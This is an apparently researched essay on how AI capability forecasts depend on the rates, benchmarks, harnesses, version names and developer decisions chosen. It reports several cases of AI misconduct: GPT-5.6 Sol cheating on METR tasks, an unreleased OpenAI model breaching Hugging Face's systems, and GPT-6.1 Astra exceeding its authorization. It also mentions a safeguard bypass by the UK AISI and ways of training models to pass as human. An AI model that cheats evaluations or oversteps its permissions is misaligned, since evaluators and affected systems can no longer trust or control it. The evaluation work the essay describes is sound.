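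The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It measures catch-up progress, or how quickly other developers can match an existing capability with less compute. For each score on an index of benchmarks, the analysis finds the model that reached it with the least training compute, then measures how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across score levels is a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gives about 60. Catching up is easier than being first because a developer can train a small model on a stronger model's answers and already knows that the goal is achievable.

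The individual results behind these figures range from a factor of 2 to 30,000, and some levels have only two or three models. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also pointed out that developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models save training compute partly by using more when they answer. The post's author expects a factor of about 20 over the next year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

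The estimates of 3 and 6 each lie within the other's range, so they do not clearly contradict each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources, including Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, that all give about 3 or 4. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, once post-training is included. It also suggests that much of the gain comes from better training data rather than better algorithms.

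*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) shows that an earlier estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress in image recognition could change by about a factor of ten depending on the accuracy chosen as the target. Early models could reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better algorithms seemed to contribute less. On a hard target, better algorithms seemed to explain nearly all the improvement. A rate estimated for one milestone may therefore be wrong for another, even in the same field.

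### A milestone that needs 100 times the compute

Suppose a scaling law implies that a milestone needs 100 times the training compute that anyone has today, and that the available compute stays fixed. If better techniques divide the requirement by r every year, the wait in years is

t = ln(100) / ln(r).

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining compute for a given loss | 3 | 4.2 years |
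| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given capability, among the best models | 6 | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training compute, including post-training | 10 | 2.0 years |
| MIRI, median | Least compute that matches an existing capability | 16 | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | The same | 60 | 1.1 years |

Two forecasters who agree about the scaling law can thus differ by three years because they use different rates. The uncertainty within a single estimate can be even larger. The 95% range of the pretraining estimate gives a wait of 2.5 to 7.9 years, and at the low end of Ho and colleagues' range the milestone never arrives.

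The wait of 1.1 years is probably too short for a milestone that no model has reached, because nobody has a stronger model to copy from. It would suit an estimate of how long a company with a hundredth of the compute will take to pass a test that a rich company has already passed. For predicting when a model will first pass, the factors of 3, 6 and 10 are better guides.

Even those factors may be too high if compute stays fixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some improvements save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. It compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. Some of what looks like steady invention may therefore come from using an old invention at a larger scale, and that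 part of the progress would stop if compute stopped growing. The evidence comes from very small models, and the researchers extrapolated by about five powers of ten to reach the scale of modern ones.

In practice, compute has grown too. If it grew fourfold each year (a figure chosen only for illustration), the waits at factors of 3, 6 and 60 would shrink to 1.9, 1.4 and 0.8 years, so the disagreement about the rate would matter less.

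Progress can also be irregular, so a forecaster who knew the average yearly rate exactly could still be years off. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the change from the LSTM to the transformer. Suppose that techniques worth a factor of 10 appear at random, once every three years on average. Over two years, there is a 51% chance that none appears and a 14% chance that at least two do, enough to cover the whole factor of 100.

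### Why better assistants may be worse imitators

These rates come from text prediction and benchmarks, and they may not apply to the Turing test. Epoch AI found that reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on about 10% of the benchmarks it examined, and that they improved very little on a test of creative writing. OpenAI reportedly saw minimal gains in personal writing. This is probably because a program can check the answer to a math problem and reward the model, but it is harder to score a story automatically. Small talk with a stranger is probably hard to score too. GPT-5 won less often than GPT-4.5, which would fit this explanation, although the longer games may also have caused the drop.

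Post-training can even make a model easier to identify as a machine. InstructGPT's raters rewarded appropriate answers that followed the user's instructions, and training a model this way produces an assistant that is informative, cooperative and willing to discuss almost anything. In Jones and Bergen's games, judges took ignorance and rudeness as signs of a human. An assistant that says it is an AI when asked also fails immediately. A company could therefore improve its product every year by its customers' standards without getting closer to passing the test.

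Developers have reasons not to train their assistants to pass as human. Most customers care more about correct answers than about whether the assistant seems human, and fraudsters could use a model that denies being a machine. Passing therefore depends on whether somebody decides to make a model seem human. Jones and Bergen did so with a persona prompt, which raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 points. The prompt's compute-equivalent gain is unknown because calculating it requires knowing how the win rate without a persona rises with compute. That trend is hard to estimate when GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA.

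A developer who wanted a model to imitate people better could train it as well as prompt it. The developer could use InstructGPT's method but ask the raters which reply a person had written, instead of which they preferred. Another option is to reward the model for fooling a program that detects AI text, although the model might learn to fool the program and not people. Either approach might need little compute, since the post-training techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Anyone with enough hardware can retrain a model that is free to download, such as LLaMa-3.1-405B.

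The date when a model passes the Turing test therefore depends partly on people's motives, which scaling laws don't include. Forecasters should specify whether they mean an assistant as sold, the same assistant with the best available prompt, or a model trained to imitate people. These three could pass in different years, and the assistant as sold might never pass.

### What developers know that outsiders do not

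Outside researchers lack much of the data needed to estimate these effects. Epoch AI writes that too little information about post-training compute is public to work out a reliable trend. The MIRI analysis left out some leading commercial models, including o1, because no good estimate of their training compute was available. Researchers therefore know most about the models that developers describe openly, which are not always the best ones.

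Developers also know about techniques they have not yet used in a product. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Amodei as saying that every leading AI company regularly finds ways to get more from its compute. He put most of these gains at a factor of about 1.2, some at about 2, and a few at about 10. Six of the small gains together would produce the factor of 3 expected in a typical year, and one large gain is worth nearly thirteen small ones. A company that has just found a large one can expect its next model to beat the public trend, and outsiders may not find out until the model is released.

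This advantage is greatest for the next model, because the developer has chosen most of its training methods. For the model after that, the developer's staff have to guess which of their current experiments will still work at a larger scale. They usually don't know what their competitors have found, and one of them may reach the milestone first.

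## Why a version number does not tell what a model can do

In 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Financial Times that he could not say exactly what GPT-5 would do that GPT-4 did not. He knew more about OpenAI's plans than any outsider and had a say in which model would be called GPT-5. Someone who forecasts that "GPT-6 will pass the Turing test" is predicting both what a future model will be able to do and what its developer will call it.

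### How GPT-5 got its number

For some years, OpenAI's version numbers gave a rough indication of training compute. Each new whole number meant about 100 times more, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). If that pattern had continued, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵, a fifteenth of that, though Epoch labels the figure speculative. Its estimate for GPT-4.5, released five months earlier, is nearly six times higher, at 3.8 × 10²⁶.

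Epoch AI attributes the drop to the reasoning training that arrived with o1 in September 2024. Until then, developers typically used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, developers could now match a model that had cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training.

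OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken more experiments, data and time than the company had, while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. These are an outsider's inferences, but they would explain an otherwise odd choice. The size of GPT-5 depended partly on what a competitor was selling in 2025, which nobody could have predicted from a scaling law in 2023.

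The name GPT-5 could easily have gone to another model. Epoch AI believes that GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build GPT-5. Josh You, one of its analysts, told Transformer that he thinks OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and considered this a disaster. If OpenAI had used the name anyway, "GPT-5" would have come out in February 2025 instead of August, with more training compute and lower benchmark scores. It might also have imitated people better, since GPT-4.5 won more of its Turing test games than GPT-5 did. Forecasts about GPT-5 would then have had different results, although the models would have been the same.

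A forecast about "the next model" is no clearer than one that names a version number. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI's next flagship, which it called "GPT-6", would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI then released models numbered 5.1 to 5.6 before it reached 6. Someone who had forecast the abilities of "the model after GPT-5" could have meant GPT-5.1, released three months after GPT-5, or GPT-6 Astra, released thirteen months after GPT-5.

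### Measuring the steps between versions

To compare these models, one needs a measure that covers all of them. A single benchmark rarely works for long, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, using the method that Ho and colleagues published. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

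expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d))),

where c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how steeply scores rise. Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores, relying on models that have taken several of the same benchmarks. A model needs results on at least four to get a value. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

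The table gives some values for OpenAI's models from Epoch AI's edition of about 1 September 2026.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 |
| GPT-5 nano | August 2025 | 141.1 | 136.9 to 143.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Fixed by definition |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
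| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | 143.6 | 141.6 to 146.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |

Later that month, Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra, the first model numbered 6, at 167. That was 5 or 6 points above GPT-5.5 Pro, the best of the models numbered 5, and therefore about half the gap of 11 or 12 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

The differences within a single version can be even larger. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 18 points higher than GPT-5.5 Instant, which scores well below the original GPT-5. For comparison, the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points since January 2026. A forecast that "GPT-5.5 will solve this problem" could be right about one product and wrong about another that OpenAI released less than two weeks later.

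Epoch AI says that in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modeling assumptions determine the intervals, much as they do for IQ, so equal steps need not be equal gains in ability. This is a fair objection to saying that one step was twice as large as another, but it does not affect the order of the models. GPT-5.5 Instant ranks below GPT-5 however the intervals are set.

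The formula also shows why people who look at different benchmarks disagree about which release improved the most. For example, two invented benchmarks could both have a slope of 0.2, with a difficulty of 150 for the easy one and 170 for the hard one.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (150) | 50% | 2% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | 91% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Astra (167) | 97% | 35% |

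Nearly all the progress on the easy benchmark happened before GPT-6, but GPT-6 made the larger jump on the hard one, even though it gained fewer points on the index.

Epoch AI re-estimates every value when it adds new results, so published values can change. In an earlier edition, GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0. By September the order had reversed, with Fable 5 at 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7. Both gaps are well within the margin of error, but the reversal would have changed the outcome of a bet on when a model would first overtake GPT-5.5 Pro, even without a new model.

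On another combined index, run by the company Artificial Analysis, GPT-6's measured gain over GPT-5.6 changed within a week. On 3 September 2026, Willison (2026) quoted the company's finding that GPT-6 Astra had scored 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points less than Claude Fable 5.1. A reader of that comparison would have concluded that the new version number meant no general progress. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol and level with Fable 5.1. The company had moved to a new version of the index in between, which may account for most of the change.

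### One model and two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and then plan how to reach it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, reports two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's moves. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

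| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but at maximum effort the gap is still 36 points. If a forecaster had set the capability threshold at 90%, Astra would have reached it at every effort level with one harness and at none with the other. Effort changes the score a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter, and a little reasoning produced a lower score than none.

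ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness. A customer who wants a job done would probably care more about the score with OpenAI's features, since those features are part of the product. Both choices are reasonable, so forecasters have to specify which harness they mean.

ARC Prize designed the ARC-AGI-3 games and tested about 500 people on them, but it also mispredicted how AI would perform. Before the launch, it expected that an AI might solve a game but would need substantially more moves than a person. With the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels.

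### How long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can finish

How testers score the same set of attempts can matter as much as the harness. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon. A 50% time horizon of two hours means the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes cheated, and its measured time horizon depended on how METR counted those attempts.

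| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needs for its estimate, which is why the range becomes so wide. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement.

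Suppose the milestone is a horizon of 40 hours, one working week. GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached it under METR's usual rule for handling cheating, but was well past it under the other two. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, which would be about a year and a half of progress if horizons doubled every four months. The way cheating is handled could therefore move the date by more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6.

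Counting a cheating attempt as a failure understates a model's ability if the model could have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success overstates that ability if the model cheated because it could not do the task. To measure ability exactly, METR would need a model that does not cheat, or tasks on which cheating does not work.

### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

Developers set some of the most consequential capability thresholds for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous capability and ties them to safeguards. The company assigns these levels largely from test results, so it needs a model to test. In August 2026, OpenAI used this process to assess GPT-6 Astra's cyberattack capability.

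On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had come to this conclusion only the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary and said that Astra "may" meet the threshold. By 1 September, the company had decided that Astra did meet it, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, the rating means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find new weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without anyone directing the individual steps.

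To pass a Turing test or a benchmark, a model has to show that it can do something, but under the "cannot rule out" standard, the developer has to show that the model can't. A model's failure on tests never fully proves that it lacks an ability, so a cautious developer may raise the alarm before anybody has demonstrated it. In Astra's case, the alarm came 25 days before the final decision. With the same test results, a more confident company might have waited for proof. A forecast that "an OpenAI model will reach Critical in 2026" is therefore partly a prediction about how much doubt OpenAI's managers will tolerate.

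Developers can also change how a capability level is defined. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework on 18 August. Any current prediction of when the next model will be rated Critical therefore relies on a rule that may not be final.

Outsiders have limited means of checking such decisions. METR tested an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test whether the final version was secure. The public record of when a model crossed a threshold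 or became safe to release therefore depends largely on the developer's word.

### Why a warning after training may come too late

Customers are hardly affected by when OpenAI discovers an ability, as long as it does so before release, but some safety measures have to start sooner. A thief could copy a partly trained model, and a model can do damage during testing. Axios reports that another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and encrypted the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If a policy requires these protections only once tests have shown a Critical ability, the model may already have had that ability for some time without the protections.

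A regulator who wants an earlier trigger needs something that is known before training starts. The version number is useless for this, and planned training compute, though better, misses some capable models. By Epoch AI's estimates, a rule for models above 10²⁶ FLOP would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5. Lowering the limit to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have covered both, but it would have missed DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released eight months after GPT-5 in April 2026. That model used about 10²⁵ FLOP and came within a point of GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

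Developers have a reasonable reply. They don't need to predict abilities before training if they test checkpoints along the way and act well before the dangerous level. How large does such a safety margin have to be? Suppose the ability rises by at most g points a month, the developer tests every m months, and new protections take d months to install. The alarm then has to sound at

danger level − g × (m + d).

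If the danger level is 100, scores rise 2 points a month, tests run every 3 months and the protections take 4 months to install, the alarm level is 86. If a new training technique doubles the rate to 4 points a month, 86 is too high. A model that scores just under 86 on one test would score about 98 on the next and reach the danger level two weeks later, three and a half months before the protections were ready.

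With the margin, a developer has to forecast the fastest plausible progress instead of the exact date. This is easier, but new techniques can still make that forecast wrong. Testing more often helps, but in this example even daily tests would leave the four months of installation, which a developer can avoid only by installing the protections early. Tests on pretraining checkpoints can also understate a model's eventual ability, because post-training and better prompts may add much of it later.

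Some evidence suggests that margins work when models change gradually. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create a danger of models automating AI research, or of models copying themselves and operating out of human control. This prediction held for a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR found to be a low-risk improvement in line with the existing trend, with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 42 minutes. METR noted, however, that OpenAI had made no risk-critical changes to the model's design, to what training rewarded or to what the model had access to. A forecast that assumes no such changes is least useful for releases that make them, and people worry most about those releases.

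Astra's case partly supports both sides. OpenAI's tests gave warning before the release, and the company slowed the release to add protections. But it said it reached its conclusion from a few days of tests on a model that already existed. If earlier checkpoints had given a clear warning, the company would probably have announced its concern sooner, although it may have had private reasons to wait.

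### When the developer keeps the model

A developer can also withhold a model, or some of its abilities, from the public. OpenAI released Astra but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers, with plans to extend them to more people working on defense. For everyone else, the system can interrupt work that looks risky. In ChatGPT, the user may have to review a flagged action, while in the version that programmers use, the task stops. An outsider who tested the public version's cyber skills would be measuring these restrictions as well as the model, and might report that the model had not reached a level that OpenAI says it has.

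In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. The model had a version number, but only OpenAI's staff could measure its abilities. A forecaster who had expected GPT-6.1 to reach some benchmark score in October could not check whether they were right about its ability.

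Withholding a model is worse for forecasters than the delay with LLaMa-3.1-405B, which anyone could have tested during the eight months before its Turing test result came out. It may also bias the public record. If developers are most likely to withhold the models with the most dangerous abilities, released models will increasingly lag behind the best existing ones, and a trend fitted to released models will predict that abilities arrive later than they do. The same trend could predict public access too early, because it doesn't account for decisions to withhold models.

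## How trends are turned into dates, and how such forecasts have fared

Most published dates for AI milestones come from people who cannot see a company's unreleased models, so they extend the record of the released ones. A forecaster picks a measure that covers old and new models, fits a curve to its growth, decides which value counts as the milestone, and reads off the date at which the curve gets there. If the measure stands at h today and doubles every T days, it reaches a threshold of H after

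wait = T × log₂(H / h)

days. The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come.

### From 16 hours to a working month

Many forecasters use METR's time horizon for this. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports. METR paid skilled people to attempt most of its 228 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and recorded how long they took. It then ran each model on the tasks several times and fitted a curve to the results:

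p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, h is its 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend, they expected it to reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

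By spring 2026, METR had estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. Going from 16 to 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings. How long that takes depends on the doubling time, and METR (2026) published several estimates of it in January, when it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Wait at the new rate |
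|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 665 days |
| From 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 443 days |
| From 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 300 days |

The choice of starting year alone therefore moves the date by a year. The starting point is also uncertain, since METR's range for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. Combining the high end with the fastest rate gives about 140 days, and combining the low end with the slowest rate gives about 840 days. Counted from the end of March 2026, the forecast date could fall anywhere from August 2026 to July 2028.

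Even this range depends on measuring longer horizons than the available tasks allowed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, none of which takes a person more than 30 hours. A horizon of 167 hours would have been a guess about tasks longer than any in the set. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating, so they fall on both sides of the 16-hour threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks include far longer ones.

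A 50% success rate is also low for someone who wants the work done. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter, so a model would need a 50% horizon of around 835 hours to complete 80% of month-long tasks. That would take another 2.3 doublings, or 210 to 460 days. The same curve gives a model with a 16-hour horizon about a 12% chance on a month-long task, so the first success on such a task could come years before reliable success.

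### Errors in the level and errors in the rate

In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to about a fifth. The same post shows that these estimates can depend heavily on a few tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes on the full set, but 7 hours and 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks it had made public. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the model was simply good at a handful of optimization problems.

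A drop of 40% is only three quarters of a doubling, so it delays a forecast by 65 days at the fastest rate and 145 at the slowest, however distant the milestone is. A mistake in the doubling time is worse because its effect grows with the length of the wait. If the true doubling time is twice the assumed one, a milestone forecast to take one year will take two, and one forecast to take five years will take ten.

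In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that errors in METR's record of how long people need for each task could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would change the doubling time by less than 10%. This check did not test the choice of tasks, which also matters. When METR enlarged its task set, the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, because the estimates for GPT-4 fell and those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose. METR had also measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler adds that the doubling time could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias he could not test.

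Multiplying the horizon by the same factor may not always mean the same increase in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated from the data how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rose for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, so the fastest of METR's three rates includes models whose horizons were still in the range where difficulty hardly rose.

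The effect may be modest. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, doubling about every 113 days. Both models were beyond the easy stretch. That pace is slower than doubling every 89 days but much faster than doubling every seven months. But two models are little evidence, and if equal multiples are not equal steps, a smooth past curve is a less reliable guide to future progress than it seems.

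### Testing a method on the past

A forecaster can check a method by hiding recent data and trying to predict it. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did this with 38 language models and six benchmarks. They fitted each method to the oldest models, predicted the next group, added that group to the data and repeated the process.

Their six methods start from either training compute or the release date. Two of them predict the benchmark score directly. The other four first predict a general measure of ability and then convert it into a score. One such measure is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The other, called PC-1, is a single number that summarizes the model's results on other benchmarks. In the Elo version the two steps are

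Elo = c × date + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × Elo + b)).

The straight line works because the best models' ratings had risen steadily over time. The second step uses the same kind of S-curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for the best models of each period.

| Measure in between | Starting from compute | Starting from the date |
|---|---|---|
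| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release dates gave better predictions than compute in both two-step versions, perhaps because, as Pimpale and colleagues suggest, they also reflect improvements in technique. They are easier to find too, since companies now rarely publish how much compute they used. But an error of 8 points is large near a threshold, and some of the test periods were as short as two months, so we can infer little from the results about forecasts two years ahead.

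They then used Elo to make real forecasts, including one for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. They expected the best systems to score 87% by January 2026 and to reach 90% around March, with a 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027. For models run with their own simple software, they expected a score of only 54% in January 2026 and did not expect 90% until January 2028. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored about 33% with that software and 62% with the best public alternative, so the difference in elicitation moved the expected date for 90% by nearly two years.

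The best models scored about 81% in January 2026, roughly three months behind the forecast curve. In the spring, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, very close to the forecast's central date for reaching 90%. This is a good result for an AI forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had worried more about being too cautious than too optimistic, because they had made no allowance for reasoning models.

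The forecast of the score was nearly right, but the benchmark had become a poor measure of coding ability. OpenAI stopped using it for that purpose in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions, so a model that solved every problem correctly might have scored only 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would push scores up.

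### Forecasts that were too slow

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best model at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025. At the end of June 2022, Google announced Minerva, which scored 50.3%.

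Google had trained its PaLM model further on mathematical text, prompted it to write out its reasoning, and taken the most common of its many answers. In 2021 hardly anyone knew how much these last two methods would help, so the earlier scores did not reflect their effect. When Steinhardt first saw the forecasters' figure for 2025, he thought it was surprisingly high.

METR's first trend was also too slow. If time horizons had doubled every seven months, they would have grown from 50 minutes in February 2025 to about 2.6 hours the following February. Opus 4.6 then scored 12 hours, or 7 hours on the private tasks alone, three to five times the prediction. Kwa and colleagues had noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, but they had too few models to be sure and gave the longer-term trend as their main result.

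Panels of experts have also tended to underestimate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Many of these experts had probably learned from earlier disappointments in AI to discount steep upward trends, a habit that served forecasters well for decades.

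More recently, AI appears to have sped up its own development more than one researcher expected. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported in November 2026 that the benchmark scores of the company's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% range as 1.5 to 2.8 and says METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator thezvi, says the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up the work by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If AI accounts for more than half of the increase from 1 to 1.9, its factor is above 1.45 and his estimate was too low. At the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation gives a factor above 1.25, so he could still be right. Outsiders cannot settle this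 because, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

### AI 2027, behind schedule and ahead of it

Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon become far more capable than people. It also includes dated predictions for the months before then, which makes it easier to check than most such scenarios.

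Early checks found that progress was slower than the scenario predicted. Replies to a post by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, compared the scenario with the results in August 2025. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that month, but the best model had about 75%. The best score had been about 64% when the scenario came out, so progress had covered roughly half of the predicted distance. One of the scenario's curves put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. When the authors graded their 2025 predictions early the next year, they estimated that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, one year of the scenario takes about 18 months.

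The steep curve came from assuming that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes 89 days and each later one takes 10% less. The first 3.4 doublings then take 266 days, against 301 at a constant rate, and nobody could tell the two curves apart in noisy data. But on the accelerating curve, infinitely many doublings fit into 890 days, so the horizon becomes infinite in under two and a half years. METR found that a constant doubling time fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a curve of this kind. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi makes the general point that small changes in how fast things accelerate can make dramatic differences in when they happen.

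By November 2026 opinion had shifted back toward earlier dates. After METR's report on Anthropic, Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 after all, and thezvi took the report to show that AI's contribution to research was several months ahead of the scenario. That same month, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the scenario was far too fast and that the gap between it and reality was growing. He based this on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their research.

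Both can be right because they measure different things. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports some of OpenAI's figures for March to October 2026. Over that period, the share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

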